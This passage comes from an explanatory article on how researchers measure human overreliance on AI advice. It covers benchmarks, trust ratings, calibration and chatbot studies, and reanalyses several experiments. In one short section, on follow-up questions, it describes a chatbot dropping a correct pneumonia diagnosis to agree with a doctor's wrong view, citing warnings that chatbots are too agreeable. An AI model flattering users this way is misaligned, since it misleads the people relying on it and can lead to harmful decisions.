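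The third experiment compared one-stage and two-stage protocols. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy between those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and those who saw it immediately. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may bring people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI.

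### What the calculation requires

The method requires knowing people's own answers. The published version of the framework assumes that people make a prediction before they see the AI's, so it suits the two-stage protocol.

Calculating the benchmark also requires repeated cases. Estimating how likely the AI is to be right about a particular hotel review would take many reviews just like it, but every review is different. If the calculation treats each review as unique, it bases the estimate on a single outcome, so the AI's chance of being right is always 0% or 100%. This overfitting makes the benchmark too high. Guo and colleagues use the inflated figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the ideal decision-maker know only which group a case belongs to. Very small groups lead to overfitting again and very large ones discard useful information, so they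 choose the number of groups by checking the results on held-out data. Studies that use the method should report both bounds, since the losses can differ considerably between them.

The third requirement is a payoff for every outcome. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an umbrella. A person loses 100 points if she is caught in the rain without one and 50 if she carries one on a dry day. With these payoffs, she should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose the AI predicts a dry day and is 60% likely to be right. If she ignores it and takes her umbrella, her expected loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30 points, against 0.4 × 100 = 40 if she leaves it at home. She is right to reject the prediction even though it is probably correct, but the standard definition would count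 her decision as underreliance on the 60% of such days that stay dry.

The payoff in an experiment can be the bonus, but in a hospital someone has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer, and doctors may reasonably disagree. The 2025 paper offers a partial solution, which is to calculate the results for a family of scoring rules and report the worst case.

These payoffs don't account for effort. In the law-school reanalysis, a right answer earns a point and there is no penalty for time spent, so a participant who reasonably decided not to spend ten minutes on a hard question appears to have misjudged the AI. The ideal decision-maker must also choose either the person's answer or the AI's, which rules out tasks where people settle on a number between the two. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation.

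Finally, the benchmark is the best an ideal reasoner could do. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists this as a limitation of its own, similar measure of the value of information. A large gap between people and the benchmark shows that useful information was available, but some of it may be impossible for any real person to use.

### Why most experimenters still use the simple rate

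The framework seems to have had more influence on theory than on how experimenters measure reliance. All 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis fall under the traditional, appropriateness or dominance view, none of which compares people with a rational decision-maker. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the framework when discussing what leads people to rely on AI, but they still say the common definition of overreliance includes accepting a wrong output.

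The theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* also splits the effect of AI help into the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge and a penalty for using it badly. Help does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. The model compares the person using AI with the person working alone, rather than with the better of the person alone and the AI alone, so it can show when people would be better off without a particular AI. In this model, if AI systems keep improving and people don't get better at using them, letting the AI decide alone eventually becomes the best option.

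Guo and colleagues (2025) used the approach to design better AI assistance. Their method estimates how much an AI's prediction could add to the information already reflected in people's decisions. In an online experiment, people improved more with an AI whose predictions could add more. They also made fewer errors when a standard explanation, which scores each feature's influence, came with a second that highlighted information missing from their own judgements.

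Researchers still use the simple rate partly because it requires no model, so they don't have to guess what participants knew, agree on payoffs or sort cases into groups.

It also shows how many of the AI's errors people accepted, which the two losses don't. In the constructed data, explanations reduce both losses, so they are clearly better by the framework's measures. But people who see explanations accept 124 of the 200 wrong predictions, compared with 90 in the original condition.

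The objection from outcomes is therefore strongest when the rate is used to blame people. The rate still measures how often errors go uncaught. If all those 124 acceptances were reasonable, a hospital that relied on doctors to catch the AI's errors would have more cause for concern, because telling them to be more careful wouldn't help. The hospital would have to give them better information or get a better AI.

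Fok and Weld make another criticism that this reply doesn't address. They imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images alone with 80% and 50% accuracy. Their AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise exactly when it is right. Both accept every right prediction and reject every wrong one, so their reliance is practically perfect. But they still have to classify the other 90% of the images on their own, so with the AI's help Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%. Fok and Weld therefore recommend judging a person and an AI by their overall performance, which researchers can report alongside the overreliance rate with no extra work.

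## How the rate relates to trust and calibration

Asking people how much they trust an AI is much easier than measuring their overreliance, because a questionnaire takes a few minutes and requires neither an answer key nor trials in which the AI is wrong. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected both measures of behaviour and ratings of some kind, such as trust or confidence.

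A trust rating can't replace the overreliance rate, because trust is a general impression of a system, while people decide whether to rely on it case by case. A lawyer may trust a research tool and still check every citation it gives her, because a false one could end her career. A colleague who thinks the same tool is unreliable may file its text unchecked because his deadline is in ten minutes. He would accept the tool's errors even though he would report less trust in it than she would.

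### Trust ratings in the meal experiment

After each block of questions, Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement". The average rating was 3.91 out of 5 with explained advice and 3.72 with cognitive forcing, but the difference was not significant. Yet cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points, an improvement that the trust ratings barely reflected.

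The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the change in trust that runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a negligible rise, so forcing may have lowered trust a little. The paper's introduction overstates the evidence for this when it says that people overrelied less in the conditions they trusted less.

Participants who gave higher trust ratings followed significantly more wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but trust did not correlate significantly with following wrong suggestions for the complete swap. Trust also did not correlate significantly with how often people followed correct suggestions in either case.

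Even where trust and overreliance are correlated, it is hard to tell which causes the other. Participants rated their trust after they had made their choices. Someone who accepts a wrong suggestion and never notices the mistake has no reason to lower their rating, so careless acceptance could lead to high trust as easily as the reverse. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) fits this explanation, since students' trust in a chatbot after a task correlated with their measured overreliance (r = .441), but their general trust in AI before the task did not correlate significantly. The published p-values imply a sample of only about 50 students, so the study could easily have missed a weak correlation between overreliance and trust before the task.

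### Following advice from a system one distrusts

People sometimes rely heavily on an AI they rate poorly. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received feedback and rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. In another experiment, participants got no feedback. They correctly estimated that a helpful assistant had made fewer incorrect statements than the less helpful ones, but this didn't affect how much they relied on each.

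In these experiments, people's ratings were generally more sensitive to the quality of the advice than their behaviour was. In the meal experiment, however, behaviour changed while trust ratings hardly moved, so neither measure is just a less precise version of the other.

The gap exists partly because people have reasons other than trust for using a system. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time, reducing workload, avoiding risks and satisfying curiosity about what the system can do. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who had little trust in AI because of its invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it because it was easy to reach and they could ask questions anonymously. This evidence comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it can explain why people use a system they distrust but can't show how many of its errors they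 accept.

A questionnaire is still useful because it can help explain a high overreliance rate. If people accept many wrong predictions and also greatly overestimate the AI's accuracy, telling them how often it errs might help. If they accept as many but already consider it unreliable, a warning probably won't help, and the designers would do better to make the predictions easier to check or give people more time to check them.

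### A correlation between trust and following advice

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) compared trust with behaviour in a fact-checking task. The 208 participants, recruited online, each saw eight claims, for example that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, they saw a language model's prediction of true or false with its stated certainty, and could open two documents containing the evidence the model had used. They had five minutes to choose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

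The AI was wrong on four of the eight claims. People used 73.4% of its correct predictions and 35.7% of its wrong ones. Afterwards they rated ten statements about the system, and their total trust scores correlated with how often they had used its predictions (r = .425). Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation between people in how often they used its predictions.

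This correlation covers correct and wrong predictions together, so it is not evidence about overreliance in particular. Someone who used only the four correct predictions would count the same as someone who used only the four wrong ones.

The figure of .425 also needs caution because it conflicts with other results in the same paper, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Participants saw one of two kinds of explanation or none, and the paper reports a *negative* correlation between trust and use of the AI in each of these three groups (−.35, −.17 and −.35). The groups had similar average trust and used the AI about equally often, so combining them could not produce a positive correlation of .425. A sign error alone wouldn't explain the conflict either, because no group's correlation would exceed .35 even with the signs reversed.

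In a July 2026 doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, Sun calls the ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust, though the ten statements are the same. Some concern willingness to rely on the system, such as whether the person would feel comfortable acting on its information. Others concern whether the system is honest or its developers had good intentions, which is weak evidence of whether someone would accept a particular verdict. Under either name, the score records what people reported about the system after using it, so it can't replace observing what they did.

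The experiment does suggest that trust could lead to overreliance by making people check less and so miss errors they could have found. People with higher trust said they used the evidence less often (r = −.29). The thesis also reports that people followed the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% when they said they hadn't. But people may also have turned to the evidence mainly when a verdict already looked doubtful.

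### Three things called calibration

Researchers often recommend "calibrated trust" as the remedy for overreliance. "Calibration" can refer to three different comparisons, and only one of them concerns which predictions people accept.

| What is being judged | What it should match | Example of a good match |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's stated confidence | How often it is right at that level of confidence | It is right on 95 of the 100 predictions it makes with 95% confidence |
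| A person's belief about the AI overall | The AI's overall accuracy | The person thinks it is right 83% of the time, and it is |
| A person's acceptance of each prediction | Whether that prediction is right | The person accepts the right predictions and rejects the wrong ones |

An AI and its user can be perfectly calibrated in the first two ways while the user accepts every error. Suppose an AI answers 150 yes-or-no questions. It gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and gets five wrong, and it gives the other 50 with 60% confidence and gets 20 wrong. Its stated confidence matches its accuracy at both levels, and it is right on 125 questions overall, or 83%.

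Ana, Ben and Chloe all know that the AI is right 83% of the time. Ana accepts every prediction. Ben accepts the high-confidence ones and rejects the other 50. Chloe also accepts the high-confidence ones, but works out the other 50 herself. She gets 40 of these right: 26 of the 30 that the AI got right, and 14 of the 20 that it got wrong.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 11 of 25 |
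| Overreliance rate | 100% | 20% | 44% |
| Right predictions rejected | 0 of 125 | 30 of 125 | 4 of 125 |
| Underreliance rate | 0% | 24% | 3% |
| Final accuracy | 83% | 77% | 90% |

All three would give the same answer on a questionnaire about how often the AI is right. Their overreliance rates differ because they use the AI's confidence differently.

Ben has the lowest overreliance rate but also the lowest accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a prediction means choosing the opposite answer, and a prediction with 60% confidence is still more likely to be right than its opposite. Ana does better by always following the AI, which is sensible when the AI is more accurate than she is and she has no other information. Chloe does best because she checks low-confidence predictions instead of rejecting them.

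People can also be careful about which predictions they accept without having a correct belief about the AI's overall accuracy. Someone who thought this AI was right only 70% of the time could make exactly the same decisions as Chloe. Skitka's flight-simulator experiment showed that underestimating an AI doesn't protect people from its errors either.

### When stated confidence is useful

Chloe's method works only because the AI's confidence differs between its better and worse predictions. If it stated 83% confidence on every question, it would still be perfectly calibrated, because it is right 83% of the time, but Chloe wouldn't know which answers to check.

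Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this second quality *metacognitive sensitivity*, meaning how well an AI's confidence separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. It is a property of the AI, whereas d′ describes how well a person tells right advice from wrong. One measure of it is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example, this is 78%. If the AI's confidence were always 83%, every pair would be a tie and the result would be 50%, no better than chance.

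Developers can often correct calibration easily after training. If an AI is right on only 80% of the predictions it makes with 95% confidence, they can change the displayed figure to 80%. But this doesn't help anyone tell which of those predictions are wrong. Improving metacognitive sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

A less accurate AI can be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right predictions from its wrong ones. Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the accuracy of someone who follows the AI exactly when it is more likely to be right than they are. For a person who is right 70% of the time on their own, the formula gives a final accuracy of about 81% with an AI that is 80% accurate but whose confidence ranks a right prediction above a wrong one only 64% of the time. It gives about 86% with an AI that is 75% accurate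 but whose confidence ranks them correctly 92% of the time. The less accurate AI loses this advantage if the person is only guessing, because they should then follow either AI whatever its confidence.

The formula makes the demanding assumption that people know how accurate they are on each question and always switch at the best point. Li and Steyvers therefore also ran an experiment in which 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which colour was the most common. An AI supplied an answer and a confidence score. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly, and the researchers report that a less accurate AI was sometimes more helpful.

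### People also follow confidence that carries no information

In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues chose the eight claims so that the AI was right half the time, both when its certainty was above 50% and when it was lower. Its certainty therefore could not help people identify its errors, but they still used its predictions more often when certainty was high (62.6% of the time) than when it was low (46.5%). They were also more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was higher.

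Relying on the displayed certainty was reasonable, because participants had no way of knowing that it was uninformative. But their response shows how an AI can cause overreliance by displaying high certainty when it is wrong. People also used nearly half of the low-certainty predictions, although a certainty below 50% implies that the verdict is more likely to be wrong than right. They may have used some of these because of the evidence documents.

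Explaining the AI's uncertainty did not significantly change overreliance. People who saw which parts of the evidence had made the AI more or less certain used 32.1% of its wrong predictions, compared with 35.5% for people who saw only the verdict and the percentage. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found no significant differences between explained advice with and without stated confidence, although their study was small enough that it could have missed a fairly large effect.

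### Tracking trust from one problem to the next

Participants in *Adjust for Trust* rated their trust after every problem, because a single rating at the end of a session can't show how trust changes or what people do when it is high. On each of 30 science questions or diagnoses, they gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them, based on everything so far. The researchers compared each rating with the person's decision on the next problem.

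The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control its calibration. For each problem, they drew a confidence score between 50% and 95%. The calibrated AI was right with that probability, so a prediction shown with 80% confidence had an 80% chance of being right. For the overconfident AI, which only laypeople worked with, they drew a second, lower probability to decide whether the prediction was right, but still displayed the original score. The calibrated AI was right on 71% of the problems and the overconfident one on 64%. Without help, laypeople were right on 67% of the science questions and doctors on 74% of the diagnoses.

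When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it predicted their reliance well. In these cases, they switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Across the three combinations of task and AI, trust correlated with the switch rate at .80 to .95, with overreliance at .50 to .78 and with underreliance at −.74 to −.90. These figures are not comparable with the much lower .425 in the fact-checking experiment, because the researchers grouped all decisions by trust level, from 0 to 10, and then correlated the level with each group's average. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and problems. The results show that reliance rises with trust on average, but not that one person's rating accurately predicts what they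 will do next.

### Adapting the interface to trust

The researchers then tried to counteract very low and very high trust. When someone's last rating was 4 or below, the next prediction came with a short explanation that supported it. When the rating was 9 or 10, the next prediction came with one or two reasons why it might be wrong. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer.

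Supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% on problems where trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10–23% on problems where trust was high. Final accuracy on these problems rose in both cases. Showing explanations all the time was generally less effective, and showing supporting explanations on every problem made doctors less accurate.

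With the calibrated AI on science questions, a ten-second wait alone before the final answer reduced overreliance among people with high trust. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before its prediction appeared did not reduce underreliance. The supporting explanations therefore probably worked because of their content rather than the delay they caused, although that delay came after the prediction instead of before it.

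The researchers also tested the approach with a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the science questions.

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each condition had only 30 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The comparisons are also weaker because the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions but not to levels of trust. An explanation on one problem can change how much a person trusts the AI on the next, so the people who still report high trust in the adapted condition may differ from those who do so in the other. Comparing results over all disagreements, regardless of trust, avoids this problem. In that comparison, the controlled experiments also mostly showed improvements, but these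 were smaller and the researchers did not test them for significance.

An interface shouldn't always try to lower high trust. If the AI is much more accurate than the user, a rating of 9 may be well calibrated, and reasons for doubt could lead the user to reject good advice. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that a better system would compare a person's trust with the AI's actual reliability.

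A product would also need to know how much its users trust it, but few people would rate their trust after every decision. The researchers therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best method's estimates correlated with people's ratings at .51 on new sessions, but no method reliably identified moments of very low or very high trust. Most of the methods also relied on knowing whether the AI's earlier predictions had been right, which in many real jobs becomes clear only much later, if at all.

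## Measuring overreliance on chatbots

In most of the experiments described so far, the aid showed one prediction on every trial, and the person accepted or rejected it. With chatbots based on language models, by contrast, people decide whether to consult the chatbot, its answer may run to several paragraphs with errors in only some of them, and a follow-up question can change its advice. The overreliance rate can still be useful, but researchers first have to decide what counts as accepting a wrong prediction and which trials to include in the denominator.

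### When people choose whether to ask

Suppose 100 people face a question that a chatbot would answer wrongly. Fifty of them ask the chatbot, and 40 of those adopt its answer. The other 50 work alone, and 10 of them reach the same wrong answer.

| What the rate counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoptions among people who asked | 40 ÷ 50 | 80% |
| Adoptions among everyone | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% |
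| Everyone whose final answer matches the chatbot's | (40 + 10) ÷ 100 | 50% |

The 80% is how often people accept the chatbot's wrong answer once they have asked it, while the 40% is how often its errors reach final decisions in a group with access to it. The 50% is a poor measure of reliance because it includes ten people who never saw the chatbot's answer.

These rates can move in opposite directions. If a redesign makes the chat window more prominent, 80 people might ask and 48 might adopt the wrong answer. The rate among those who ask falls from 80% to 60%, but the rate among everyone rises from 40% to 48%. The rate among those who ask may fall only because the 30 additional people were already better at spotting errors.

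Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran an experiment in which this choice of denominator matters a great deal. They gave 359 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five.

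In the experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could open a chat window with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short justification.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which people used the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Adopted its answer, as a share of those trials | 92.7% | 79.8% |
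| Adopted its answer, as a share of all trials | 50% | 42% |
| Final answer was right | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 42% is the product of the two figures above it (0.528 × 0.798). The same behaviour gives an overreliance rate of 80% if the denominator includes only trials on which people asked the chatbot, and 42% if it also includes trials on which they didn't. Counting people who reached the chatbot's wrong answer without asking it would raise the 42%, perhaps considerably, because the researchers had chosen the answer that people tend to give anyway. The raised figure couldn't exceed 68.5%, the share of these trials that ended in any wrong answer.

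The group without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right, so access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. People used the chatbot on 52.8% of trials. If having it available made no difference on the other trials, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the trials where they used it (14.3 ÷ 0.528). They adopted the wrong answer on 80% of those trials, so they would probably have been right without help only about a third of the times they adopted it.

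The choice of denominator also affects measured underreliance. People who asked the chatbot rejected only 7.3% of its right answers, but in 29% of all trials where the chatbot had the right answer, the person still answered wrong. People who asked and then rejected the advice accounted for four of those 29 percentage points, and people who hadn't asked accounted for the other 25.

A rate based only on the times people consulted the chatbot also overrepresents people who trusted AI more, because they used it more often. They were also more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Researchers should therefore publish both how often people consulted the chatbot and how often they followed its answers.

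Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which they say they observed. Their main evidence is that people's accuracy rose and fell with the chatbot's. But we can't tell from accuracy whether people failed to check the answer or checked it and found it convincing. The confidence ratings are more suggestive, because people with access to the chatbot were more confident on average than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

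In another of their experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. Among those who asked the chatbot, adoption of wrong answers fell from 80.0% to 57.7%, while adoption of right ones rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. The researchers introduced the payment and feedback together, so either could be responsible. Accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so participants may have rejected more wrong answers because they solved more puzzles themselves, not because they became better at judging the advice.

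### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course assessed six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the chatbot.

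The health-care newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Physicians in the group exposed to the errors had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the error-free group, and their rate of correct first-choice diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points lower. The newsletter also reports a 14-point reduction in diagnostic score, but the two averages are only 11.6 points apart. The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment.

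The difference in scores is useful evidence of harm, but it isn't an overreliance rate, although the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, says its method "precisely quantifies automation bias". A physician could lose points without adopting the chatbot's error, or adopt it and still earn credit for other parts of the reasoning. Both groups also had a chatbot, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice, as in the mammogram study.

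The average may also understate the effect of reading a wrong suggestion. If it covers all six cases and the errors affected only the three that contained them, the gap on those three was about 23 points. If the errors also affected only the 70% of physicians who used the chatbot, the gap for them was about 33 points. These are rough figures from a small trial, but a large effect can look moderate when consultation is optional and only some of the advice is wrong.

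### When people can say "I don't know"

Most tests of decision aids force people to choose an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question can also decide that they don't know, and an experiment without that option can't show whether the chatbot makes people less likely to choose it.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose ones that their chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. People in the AI groups could choose whether to see the chatbot's answer in the first four experiments, but it appeared automatically in the last. "Paid" participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong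 one, and neither gained nor lost by abstaining.

| Experiment | Abstained, no AI | Abstained, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

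Access to the chatbot almost eliminated abstention, whether or not people had to ask for the answer. It also made people less accurate and much more confident. In experiment 2, unpaid participants' average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, and paid participants' was 38 without AI and 74 with it.

Payment helped a little. It made people consult the chatbot less often (in experiment 3, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3) and give more right answers when they had access to it. It had no significant effect on abstention in experiment 2, when the researchers explained the rule only once. In experiment 3, they repeated the rule before every question, and payment increased abstention both with and without AI. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments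 that tested it.

The paper doesn't give the overreliance rate, because the researchers recorded whether people were right, wrong or abstained, but not whether a wrong answer matched the chatbot's. The published figures still allow a rough estimate. In experiment 4, unpaid participants answered wrongly 92% of the time with AI and 38% without it. The chatbot therefore caused about 53 more wrong answers per 100 questions, and participants probably adopted its answers between 53% and 92% of the time.

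The true rate is probably near the top of that range. For each question, the researchers showed each participant one of three recorded answers. Only one of the 18 recorded answers, that a cartoon turtle is green, counted as acceptable. Someone who copied every answer would have been right about 6% of the time, and participants were right 7% of the time.

An experiment that records people's answers should include abstentions in the denominator of the overreliance rate. If 100 people see a wrong chatbot answer, and 60 adopt it, 20 give a different answer and 20 abstain, the rate is 60%. Leaving out the abstentions would raise it to 75%, although the 20 people who said "I don't know" also declined to accept the chatbot's error. When the chatbot is right, abstaining counts as underreliance but may do much less harm than giving a wrong answer, so researchers should also report abstentions separately.

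### What a test with almost only wrong answers can show

Marcoccia and colleagues used questions that the chatbot got wrong and assigned people to the groups at random, which gave them clear evidence of how wrong advice affects abstention, accuracy and confidence.

The researchers also argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. It was, but participants had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions it couldn't answer. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In experiment 2, paid participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. If that confidence had been justified, they would have gained almost five cents per question by answering. But it was badly misplaced, and by the same rule their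 actual answers lost them about six cents per question, compared with one cent for people without AI.

This experiment barely measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, because participants received hardly any right advice. Someone who distrusts all chatbots would appear to be an excellent judge of advice.

It also doesn't show how often people accept errors in everyday use, which also depends on how often chatbots make them. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as much when the advice is usually right. If it does, that may be a benefit, because people would be replacing "I don't know" with right answers.

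### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Even a short answer can be partly right. One of the chatbot's recorded answers about *Bend It Like Beckham* described white uniforms with dark blue trim. The uniforms are white and red, but the researchers accepted "white" as an answer, so someone could have scored a point by repeating half of the chatbot's reply.

Longer answers make this problem much worse. If a chatbot writes a page with 19 true statements and one false one, it makes little sense to call the whole page a wrong prediction, or to call someone overreliant for using it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people can rely on one part of an answer and reject another, and suggest measuring acceptance of each part separately.

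Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, used a score of this kind. They asked 77 people to summarise a 700-word scientific article with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had planted 11 errors in its version of the article. For example, it said that sneezing flushes out cells, when the article said particulates. In a second task, participants planned a trip to Copenhagen, and the chatbot had 20 false details to offer, such as wrong admission prices. The score for both tasks was:

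overreliance = planted errors in the person's final text ÷ planted errors in total

Someone whose summary repeats four of the 11 errors scores 36%. But a person can leave out a wrong claim without noticing that it's wrong. Suppose two people each receive an answer with 15 right claims and five wrong ones, and use it to write a summary.

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims kept | 2 | 1 |
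| Wrong claims corrected | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong claims left out | 1 | 4 |
| Right claims kept | 14 | 3 |
| Right claims left out | 1 | 12 |
| Errors kept, as a share of all errors shown | 40% | 20% |
| Errors kept, as a share of those kept or corrected | 50% | 100% |

Tom scores lower on the usual calculation only because his summary is so short. He didn't correct anything. Calculating the score from only the errors that someone kept or corrected shows this, but it can make a person who deliberately deleted errors look worse than they are. The safest course is to publish how many errors people kept, corrected and left out, and how many correct claims they lost.

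In a free conversation, the denominator also has to reflect which errors each person saw. The Copenhagen chatbot gave false details when people asked about the relevant topics. Someone who saw ten of the 20 planted errors and repeated five would score 25% if the denominator was all 20, but 50% if it was the ten they saw. The 25% figure describes the quality of the final plan, while the 50% figure is closer to an overreliance rate.

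To score answers this way, researchers should split them into claims that can be judged separately, and mark each claim right or wrong before reading what participants wrote. If one mistake leads to others, they should count as a single error. For example, a chatbot that puts a museum in the wrong city will probably also get its address and the nearest station wrong. Two people should then score the final texts independently. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the errors in the trip plans, which saves time, but a person should check a sample of its judgements. Some errors also matter far more than others, and one wrong dose in a medical summary may be worse than five wrong dates.

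The researchers measured overreliance differently in the third task. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness in an emergency on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. The researchers calculated how much further people's rankings were from the experts' when they had the chatbot, then rescaled the results from 0 for the least affected participant to 1 for the most affected. This accounts for what people would have done alone, but a score of 0.5 only places someone relative to the other participants. It doesn't mean that they accepted half of the errors, and it can't be compared with a score from another study.

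### When a follow-up question changes the advice

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot about a patient and it correctly suggests pneumonia. She replies that she thinks the problem is heart failure. The chatbot then agrees with her and explains why heart failure fits the symptoms, and she records that incorrect diagnosis. Her decision is underreliance if we compare it with the chatbot's first answer, which was right and which she rejected, but overreliance if we compare it with the last answer, which was wrong and which she accepted.

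Ibrahim and colleagues warn that chatbots tend to be too agreeable and can reinforce what people already believe, so this case is realistic. Both descriptions are incomplete, because the doctor made the error herself, but the chatbot's agreement may have stopped her from reconsidering it.

Liu and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by instructing their chatbot to stand by its errors when participants challenged it. This keeps the advice the same for everyone and makes the results easier to interpret. But it also means participants couldn't catch errors by asking "are you sure?" and seeing whether the answer changed, as people can in practice. The researchers also told participants to use the chatbot and warned that those who didn't take the experiment seriously might be paid less. This probably encouraged participants to rely on it, so the scores are a poor guide to what people would do by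 choice.

If a chatbot can change its answer during a trial, counting only the trials where its final answer is wrong can make careful people look more overreliant than they are. They may ask better questions that lead the chatbot to correct its mistakes, and those successes would then be left out of the denominator. To avoid this, researchers can randomly assign whether the chatbot's first answer is right or wrong and keep every trial with a wrong first answer in the main analysis. They can then report separately how often the chatbot changed its answer and whether people accepted the new one.

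### Measures that go beyond the final answer

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers stop relying on a single measurement at the end of a task. For example, researchers could compare the chatbot's text with the person's by counting edits or measuring how similar individual sentences and paragraphs are in meaning. They could also follow a conversation turn by turn to see whether an early suggestion affects what the person decides later.

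These measures show how much of a chatbot's output people use, but not whether they are right to use it. In the article about sneezing, changing "cells" back to "particulates" corrects an error with a single edit. Someone who rewrites the whole paragraph but keeps "cells" has made many edits and still accepted the error. Text similarity is therefore useful alongside claim-by-claim scoring, but can't replace it.

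They also propose judging reliance by outcomes when a question has no right answer. They would call it overreliance if someone relies on a chatbot and doesn't achieve what they wanted, and underreliance if someone fails without it but would have succeeded with it. For advice about a career or a relationship, researchers might have to wait weeks or months to learn the outcome. The proposal would extend the measurement to questions that the standard rate can't cover, but it strengthens the objection to judging decisions by their results. A person who follows excellent advice about a job interview and loses out to a better candidate would count as overreliant.

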